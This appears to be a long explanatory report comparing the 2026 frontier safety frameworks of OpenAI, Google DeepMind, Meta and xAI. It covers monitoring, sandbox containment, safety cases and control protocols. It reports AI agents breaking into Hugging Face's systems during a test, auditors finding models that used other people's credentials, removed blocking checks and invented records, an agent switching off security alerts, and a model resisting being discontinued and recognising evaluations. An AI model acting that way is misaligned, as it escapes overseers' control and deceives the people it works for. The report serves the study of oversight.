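OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and the views of experts. It responded by tightening security, pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools), including in training and testing.

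OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the confirmation, which came on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen these flaws in its training data, staff built a new test from twenty serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model at the High level, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective enclosure, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

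The expert assessments are the strongest evidence because they match the threshold's wording most closely. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover few. OpenAI therefore relied on judgement, as the framework allows, and chose the more cautious reading.

Under the framework, OpenAI now needed safeguards strong enough for both development and release, and had to halt development until it had specified them. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, but continued smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls. This satisfied the rule only if the new internal requirements count as a specified Critical standard. OpenAI treated them as adequate, but the framework contains no such standard to compare them with, and OpenAI had not made the update it had expected to make first.

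For Astra's release, OpenAI set out to close two routes to severe harm, the first of which was misuse. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one request in twelve still succeeded against the model alone, so OpenAI also used classifiers, monitored suspicious accounts more closely and refused them a wider range of requests. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI warned that the protections could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

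The second route was a misaligned model acting without any malicious user. OpenAI tested how Astra reacted when an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions. Astra could stop, look for a safer method, try much the same thing again, or exploit a badly configured system to get past the reviewer, but it never tried to get past the reviewer. OpenAI also gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

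The difference between the models is large, but OpenAI ran both tests itself in simulated settings, and a capable model may recognize a planted temptation. The improvement did not carry over to Astra's intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts that the successor was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its authority, and that OpenAI shelved it. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, after concluding that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm.

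### What the Hugging Face breach showed

The test with the planted targets was OpenAI's response to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Astra was not involved. The agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, and no customer had asked the agents to attack anyone.

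OpenAI was not monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not extended monitoring to every training run or test in which a model used tools.

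The framework left the same gap. Its procedures began with a planned deployment, and OpenAI extended them to a model still in development only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk. The rule on misalignment for High cyber models covered large-scale internal deployment. A model under test did not clearly fall under either provision. A test can be one of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, since staff remove the model's refusals, give it strong tools and ask it to do the most harmful things it can. OpenAI had designed the test to determine which safeguards a model would need later, and gave less thought to those needed during the test.

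When the breach happened, OpenAI already had some of the necessary protections on its public products. It later tested them against the incident and believes they would have prevented the breach. If so, its researchers were using its models with weaker safeguards than its customers had.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different problem that internal use had caused that summer. A limited number of employees had begun using a model built to work on difficult problems for long periods, and it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Long tasks give a model more opportunities to do something unwanted, and a short test can't reproduce all of them.

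California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited the breach as one of eighty incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Monitoring during training

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would change the Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. The one new requirement it described in detail is that every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol must now be monitored during reinforcement learning and during tests that involve tools. OpenAI's recent safety documents deal mostly with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

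The monitoring system first uses simple classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a small unit of text) it produces. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which are slower and more expensive to run. They examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the staff on duty to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

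This arrangement puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which the framework did not do for training. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the activity being monitored. An agent can do a great deal of damage in half an hour, so the system depends on strong containment to limit the harm before anyone responds.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. For now, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

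The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines, which have three parts. The first is alignment training. Models often learn to cheat because a trick that satisfies the grading software earns the same reward as honest success. OpenAI recommends removing opportunities to cheat from training tasks and penalizing models that exploit them. It also recommends that developers track how often a model detects that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Under the guidelines, the grading software should not have access to the model's written reasoning. If it did, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving as before, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

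The second part is containment. Developers should use versions of the model from the current training run to attack the model's sandbox (the closed computing environment it works in) and every service it can reach. Staff can then repair weaknesses before a more capable version finds them. The third part is monitoring, which should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on duty and pause the run automatically. OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that investigations are reliable.

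A developer that followed all of this would have had to consider, before the test began, most of what went wrong in July. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. thezvi doubts they would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carries them out in full.

OpenAI has since described three sources of evidence in *How we measure alignment*, from 3 December. Fixed tests show whether a known problem has returned. Observation of training and everyday use can reveal new problems, as when an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Finally, OpenAI gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and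 invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core part of its safety cases.

### A review at each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI extended the approach to a model's whole development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides development into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | What OpenAI must establish |
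|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Isolation and monitoring | Containment holds against the model's abilities, and there is growing evidence that the model is aligned |
| Internal deployment | On practical tasks for employees | Monitoring of all use with tools, and more reliance on alignment and limits built into the system | The protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and reach inside the company |
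| External deployment | With customers and the public | Alignment and system limits, backed by monitoring in most settings | The protections are sufficient for wider access and, for a High or Critical model, meet the Preparedness Framework |

The balance shifts because isolating a model more tightly makes it less useful. During research, OpenAI staff can cut the model off from outside systems and don't yet need to trust it. A coding assistant for employees needs access to real files and systems, so safety depends more on whether the model behaves well.

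At the research stage, OpenAI separates each workload from the computer it runs on and cuts the whole group of machines off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents OpenAI has isolated them from. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The August targets were 30 minutes, so the 35-second figure suggests that the slow part of an emergency stop is now noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

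OpenAI also assesses a model's monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to supervise than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability matters at every stage because a model could become harder to monitor as it becomes more capable.

The staged reviews fix the framework's main omission, because they begin before anyone plans a deployment. The Safety Advisory Group may have a smaller role in them, though. The framework sends the group every Capabilities Report, whereas OpenAI says only that the new decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. OpenAI has also begun to admit embedded evaluators from four outside organizations, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

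### The rewritten framework has yet to appear

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The August announcement gave no date, and in September the company was still working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows other work in the meantime, including Control Room, introduced on 9 November to track and stop AI workloads. The April 2025 framework therefore remains the formal policy, and blog posts describe much of what OpenAI now does beyond it.

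OpenAI (2026) published a separate document with a similar name, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European Code of Practice. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might evade the mechanisms meant to oversee them. The distinction between the two documents matters because California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under its law. OpenAI wrote this framework before the breach, and it is not clear that the reviews announced in November are part of it.

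### OpenAI's answers to the four questions

OpenAI expects capabilities to improve quickly and in frequent steps. It moved to automated tests in 2025 because it was improving models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It promised to review the framework at least once a year, but its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity came only about seven months after its first rated High. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that protection can grow with the threat.

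OpenAI assumes that tests can show when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability, and it tracks only capabilities it thinks can be tested well. It treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. It is more doubtful about alignment, which it says nobody can test in every situation a model might meet. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, though one might fear the opposite. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative. OpenAI adds that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

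OpenAI plans to align models mainly through training. It is improving the systems that assign rewards, training models to be honest about their actions and limits, and applying these methods at more stages. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it also uses isolation and monitoring. It hopes future models will be so well aligned that the monitors never have to intervene.

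OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under the framework, including whether to stop, and can act without its safety advisers. The board can overrule leadership. Since August, staff on duty have also been able to pause a suspicious training run or test, and OpenAI expects them to do so unless they can quickly rule out a serious breach.

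## Google DeepMind: critical capability levels and a research plan that lists its assumptions

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. It has replaced the text three times since, and version 3.1 (17 April 2026) was still the latest on the company's list in late July. The first version had a pause clause covering both development and release. The current version requires approval before release and some internal uses, but its only condition on development concerns security, and the company can meet that condition in several ways. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers published a long plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI that lists the assumptions it depends on.

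### The critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets out five Critical Capability Levels, each with a recommended level of security for the model's weights. It also introduces Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

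| Level | What a model at this level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Critical: cyber | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Critical: harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
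| Critical: AI research acceleration | Has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| Critical: AI research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |
| Tracked: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | None set |
| Tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that staff can't rule out its undermining human control | None set |

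These definitions used to contain more numbers. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a model reached one of the cyber levels if it cut the cost of a severe attack at least tenfold compared with 2024 tools. Its example of accelerated research was double the 2020 to 2024 pace. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped both figures. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The new wording connects each level more directly to harm, but makes it harder for an outsider with the test results to tell whether a model has crossed one.

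The automation level is close to Anthropic's threshold for automated R&D, but Anthropic's threshold allows a higher cost, so an expensive model could cross it first. A model reaches the acceleration level only after progress has sped up, so any useful warning has to come earlier.

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. Google DeepMind added level 2+, which extends RAND's second level to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for example through background checks, searches of the training data for tampering, and a team that can respond at any hour. Level 3 may add measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own, and level 4 may isolate the weights and strengthen the data centres. Google DeepMind acknowledges that states might want to steal a model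 that reaches the critical capability level for cyber, but recommends only level 2+ because defenders could use AI too and stronger security would slow innovation.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels in version 3.0, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has an equivalent threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) ran experiments that recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or a model explicitly instructed to do so. Researchers then measured whether attitudes and behaviour had changed. They studied both how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. Such experiments can show that a model changes people's minds, but a further argument is needed to show that this could cause harm on a severe scale, and Google DeepMind still calls this level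 exploratory.

### From an early warning to a decision

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the tests to give a warning before a model came within one of these intervals of a critical capability level. Later versions kept the warning, which Google DeepMind calls an alert threshold, but dropped the fixed intervals.

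Google DeepMind now promises a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It will repeat the assessment for a later version if new abilities could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided its reviewers would accept the risk even if the model had reached a critical capability level. The framework sets no similar deadline for a model that only employees use, although Google DeepMind says it manages risk throughout development.

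Google DeepMind publishes its findings in safety reports, including one for Gemini 3 Pro. Suppose, for example, that a new Gemini model is far better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting software flaws. Staff give it suitable tools and extra computing power, as a serious attacker would, and it passes the alert threshold for cyber attacks. They then estimate how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they can update the alert threshold. This is sensible if the old tests have become too easy, but it also lets the company change the threshold after a model has passed it.

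If the model has reached the critical level, staff build safeguards, such as refusal training and account monitoring, attack them to find weaknesses, and then write a safety case. Google DeepMind can release the model only after what it calls "the appropriate governance function" decides the remaining risk is acceptable. Its members may consider how widely the company will offer the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. They may also weigh marginal risk, which is lower if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections.

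For the AI research levels, the same review applies to some internal deployments. Version 3.0 required it before large-scale internal use, and version 3.1 requires it before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building security systems. The new test covers small projects that could do great damage, but a large internal deployment no longer needs a review just because of its size.

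### How the pause clause disappeared

The four versions give different answers to what happens if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | What other developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google DeepMind "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps to ensure that models don't reach a critical level without adequate protection | Not a stated condition |
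| 2.0, February 2025 | The response "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold | Adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether others adopt similar rules |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold. Release and large-scale internal use of AI research models must wait for an adequate safety case | Rivals' weaker safeguards can count in favour of release |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a hold. Release and high-risk internal use must wait until the remaining risk is acceptable | As in 3.0 |

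The original promise was weaker than it first appears, because Google DeepMind could avoid a pause by taking other steps, such as running more precise tests. But it did commit the company to ensuring that no model would reach a critical level without appropriate security.

Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind has instead listed the conditions under which it considers a risk acceptable. To continue developing a model at a critical level, the company must meet a security condition, but it doesn't need safeguards against misuse or misalignment. It can meet the security condition by reaching the recommended level, by judging its existing security adequate (for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models), or by deciding that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. METR's 2025 comparison counts Google DeepMind among the companies with a condition for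 halting development. Readers of the current text have to infer such a condition from the security requirement, because Google DeepMind doesn't say what it would do if it failed to meet that requirement.

The second of the three ways lets Google DeepMind take rivals' practices into account in any ordinary decision. It works as a competitor clause, but without the conditions that OpenAI attaches to its own.

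The later versions are stricter in other respects. They require reviews in more cases than version 2.0, which required an approved safety case only for a general public release. Misalignment has also moved from an illustrative section into the binding rules. Once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, staff must periodically assess the risk it poses, including in high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. But version 3.1 drops a second level, described in versions 2.0 and 3.0, at which a model could undermine human control even while monitors read its reasoning. Google DeepMind had no safeguard for such a model and listed the problem as future work.

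### Five assumptions behind the research plan

The framework refers readers to the research plan for the safeguards themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without severe harm. Its example is a system that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues chose between methods that might offer strong theoretical guarantees but arrive too late and rougher methods that would be ready sooner, based on five assumptions about how AI will develop.

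The researchers' first assumption is that developers will continue with the current paradigm, in which more computing power, more data and better algorithms make learning and search more effective. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the researchers cite an estimate that a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. Most of the plan consists of changes to how developers train and monitor models built within this paradigm. If progress stalled, both the plan and the dangers it addresses would become less relevant. If another paradigm took over, the researchers say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

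Their second assumption is that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable people, as chess programs did. The best chess program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest any human has reached is 2882, a gap that gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. People can't reliably supervise a system that understands its work so much better than they do, so the plan uses AI to help supervise AI. The researchers expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety.

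The researchers are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with measures that a developer could quickly add to its existing training process. This leaves slower research, such as mathematical proofs about software or a theory of how agents behave, outside the main plan, though they think it deserves funding.

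Shah and colleagues also consider it plausible that recursive self-improvement will accelerate progress. People might then have very little time to notice a new problem and respond, so AI would have to take over more of the safety work. They expect AI to speed up safety and capability research at roughly similar rates in the near term, because both involve running experiments, building datasets and designing reward systems. They say the longer term is hard to predict, and that safety research may need extra investment if it falls behind.

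The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general capabilities won't make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. It doesn't limit the speed of progress. A company could go through several generations of models in a few months without violating it, as long as each generation was only moderately better than the one before. The researchers rely on continuity to test their methods on each generation and correct mistakes before the next. It also lets them prepare for the next few steps up in scale and leave greater capabilities until later. If progress accelerates, those capabilities may arrive very soon, and the researchers would depend on AI-assisted safety research to keep up.

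### Two lines of defence against misalignment

Shah and colleagues identify four sources of harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes by a model, and structural problems that arise between many people, organizations or systems. They address only the first two. The plan's section on misuse mostly explains the reasoning behind the framework, but the plan adds much more on misalignment, beginning with an attempt to train a model that pursues the right goals.

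The main difficulty is judging work that the judge doesn't fully understand. With amplified oversight, the researchers aim for a verdict as good as a person would reach if they knew all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think. One method is to have two copies of a model criticize each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other has a reason to find and explain it. Developers then use these verdicts to train the model. It may still behave badly in situations it never met in training, so they also search for cases where it fails and train it on those, a step the researchers call robust training.

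The second line of defence is for a model that turns out misaligned anyway. Developers limit its permissions, keep logs and confine it to secure environments, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust. As in OpenAI's system, a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. The researchers also warn, as OpenAI does, that training a model on what its monitor finds could teach it to hide bad behaviour.

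A red team tests these defences by training or instructing a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for real damage, and the developer sees how far it gets. The result can support a safety case based on supervision, but only if the monitors are trustworthy. AI monitors could also be misaligned and withhold what they detect.

The researchers describe three other kinds of safety case. The simplest is that a model is incapable of causing severe harm. They considered this argument suitable for the models of early 2025 but warned that it might soon stop working. A developer could also argue from the training process that the model must have learned the intended goal, though it is unclear how to show that training covered enough situations. The most ambitious argument would require understanding the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, which the researchers say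 they are far from being able to do.

The second line of defence cannot replace the first. A well-guarded but misaligned model might do no serious damage and still be of little help in aligning its successor. It could put little effort into the work or sabotage it, and research on new problems is hard to check. Only an aligned model can be expected to try its best. Bootstrapping, the researchers' term for using each generation of aligned models to help align the next, therefore depends entirely on the first line of defence.

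### What the plan leaves for later

Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence to future research because it would probably have capabilities that nobody can yet foresee. They expect automated researchers to replace human ones before superintelligence arrives, so earlier AI systems would do most of the work of making it safe.

The plan covers recursive self-improvement by AI systems that do the same sort of research as people, including the danger that a misaligned system sabotages its work. It excludes systems that edit their own weights, which the researchers did not expect in the foreseeable future. It also leaves open how to speed up safety research if self-improvement benefits capability research more.

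The plan also leaves out goal drift. A model that learns a great deal while it is being used might come to understand the world differently and change its goals, which could undo the effects of its training. The researchers thought this unlikely in the near term, partly because AI systems were poor at learning new skills on the spot. They cited, among other examples, ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. That evidence is now out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. A high score doesn't show that a model's goals will drift, but the researchers had recommended tracking how well models learn new skills on the spot to notice when drift became more plausible.

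### The plan's answers to the four questions

Google DeepMind prepares for a short timeline and a sudden increase in the pace of progress, though it does not commit to a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. It reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the rules have become inadequate. It can also test more often if progress reduces its safety margin.

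The research plan assumes that tests can detect a dangerous capability before a model fully acquires it, though it says the assessments will often be partly subjective. To assess a model's ability to do AI research, Google DeepMind may also rely on records of how much its own research has sped up, since it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to automate that work. Methods for testing safeguards are less developed. A red team can measure how difficult it is to extract a dangerous capability from a model, but Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to relate that difficulty to the overall risk.

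Google DeepMind expects to align models through training, with AI systems helping people judge the results, and to contain the damage if that fails. Its researchers call the plan a research agenda and say many of the problems it covers remain unsolved.

Google DeepMind decides for itself whether to stop, but the framework no longer identifies who in the company has that power. Version 2.0 named three councils that might review a response plan, including the AGI Safety Council. The current governance section is three sentences long and names none. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security but calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the appropriate government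 authorities, but it does not give them a say in whether the work continues.

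## Meta, xAI and the developers with no published framework

Plans differ more among other developers than among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works back to how a model could contribute to them. xAI set numerical test scores that its models had to meet before release, then removed the numbers. Four other well-known developers, three in China and one in France, had published no framework by early June 2026.

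### Meta starts from the catastrophe

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it on 7 April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The current version lists outcomes to prevent, such as people with low or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons. Staff and outside experts describe the routes to each outcome, which Meta calls threat scenarios, and the abilities a model would need to help someone follow them. Meta then tests for those abilities. Meta starts with the outcomes because they change more slowly than the models do.

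| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | The model gives significant help towards a threat scenario. Do not release it. | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with proven safeguards. |
| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards can't prevent this. Stop development. | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one despite safeguards. Develop only with proven safeguards. |
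| Areas covered | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides on release | "A leadership team" | The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) says a model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. That is a very high bar, and once two companies have similar models, both might fall short of it. "Substantially contribute" only requires the model to be a material factor, so the new thresholds should catch dangerous models earlier.

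Meta also softened its description of what happens next, changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, according to its change log. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts Meta among four companies that have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest. Under the old framework, Meta had to pause while it investigated, but it could resume once it had adequate safeguards. If it found other obstacles between the scenario and a catastrophe, it could also add them to the framework and move the model down to high risk. The new framework has a similar effect, because Meta may continue development only once its risk assessments are complete and its safeguards are in place and validated.

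Meta gives some numerical thresholds, mostly to decide when to test further. In cybersecurity, staff begin with simple hacking challenges and give the model ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta treats the model as high risk and holds back deployment until staff have run harder tests, such as breaking into a corporate network without setting off an alarm. A model that succeeds on 13% of independent attempts at a challenge has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰), so a model that fails most attempts can still reach the threshold.

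The director of alignment and risk runs this process, and the chief AI officer must approve deployment. Meta's board provides general oversight. Specifying who is responsible is an improvement on "a leadership team", but nobody outside Meta has to agree to the deployment.

### Loss of control and the first model tested

Meta considers it unrealistic to list every disaster that an uncontrolled model might cause, so it watches for failures in two things people need to stay in control: testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. Testing could fail because AI development moves faster than testing can keep up, or because a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Monitoring could fail because a model disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

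Meta's staff first check for basic abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or pursuing a second, conflicting task without doing much worse on the main one. If a model has any of these abilities, staff run harder tests, including tests of whether it can do a senior research engineer's work or deceive its monitors. If they can't confidently rule out that the model evaded detection, Meta treats it as if it had demonstrated that ability.

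Meta first reported results under the new framework on 28 April 2026, in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Meta concluded that Muse Spark was probably high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower after Meta added refusals and monitoring. It also rated the model's loss-of-control risk moderate or lower.

One result behind that second rating was close to Meta's limit. Meta gives a score of at most 50% on the Agentic Misalignment test as an example of what it would accept, and Muse Spark scored 47.7%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, so a much stricter limit was achievable. In controlled settings, Muse Spark showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being discontinued.

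Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognized evaluations more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then found that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in three of twenty evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make a whole set of tests look credible, and that observing behaviour alone could not rule this out.

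### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

Meta has a long history of releasing model weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall open weights and that users can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further). It also finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when an open release is safe.

Meta applies the same framework to open and closed deployments but assumes a stronger attacker for open ones, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*. Meta's staff must consider what someone could do by training the model further, and they train it on dangerous subjects themselves to estimate the most it could do. They must then show that the safeguards would withstand a realistic attack. That would be very hard to show for a model like Muse Spark, whose safety depends partly on monitoring that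 Meta can't carry out on other people's computers.

In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model trained with the help of Muse Spark through distillation. According to Meta's model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the framework does not cover Muse Glimmer because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, testing its knowledge of chemistry and biology but inferring its cyber and loss-of-control ratings from Muse Spark's.

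The inference is reasonable for raw ability, since a model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous. But when Meta rated Muse Spark's cyber risk, it also cited the model's refusals and Meta's monitoring for misuse. Someone who downloads Muse Glimmer can try to train away its refusals and does not have to monitor for misuse.

### xAI sets numbers, then removes them

xAI, which makes the Grok models, began with an unfinished plan. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, gave "X% (e.g. 15%)" as the threshold on a test of practical virology, beside an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. xAI promised an update within three months and took six. The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), had no threshold for virology. It set two conditions for deployment:

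- The model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK.

Both conditions concern a model's behavior rather than its capabilities. A model could become far more capable and still meet both, as long as it kept refusing and did not lie more often. xAI listed several tests of dangerous knowledge and skills but set no limits for them.

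MASK measures whether a model says what it believes when it has a reason to lie. Suppose a tester asks a model whether a company's product has a defect, and the model answers yes. The tester then tells it to act as the company's press officer and protect sales, and asks again. If the model now denies the defect, it has contradicted its own belief. Comparing the two answers separates lying from ignorance, because a model that sincerely gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken rather than lying.

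A model meets xAI's limit on MASK if it lies in fewer than half of the test's situations. In Meta's comparison, Muse Spark, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored between 83 and 91 on MASK, where higher is better, so leading models can do much better than xAI's limit requires. Meta's example of an acceptable score, at least 40%, is also undemanding.

Even a perfect score on MASK would not rule out the main danger, which is a misaligned model that deceives its developers to pursue a goal of its own. MASK tests whether a model lies when a prompt pressures it to, and such a model might answer every question honestly, particularly if it recognized the test. xAI itself warned that models may change their behaviour when they can tell they are being evaluated. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic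 misalignment risk". That is slightly too strong, since a model that lies readily under pressure is harder to supervise. But a decision about loss of control requires much more evidence than a MASK score.

xAI kept both numbers in December 2025, in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). They are missing from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which refers to "risk tiers" without stating them and no longer names its benchmarks. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires measurable tiers, so it may define them in a document it has not published.

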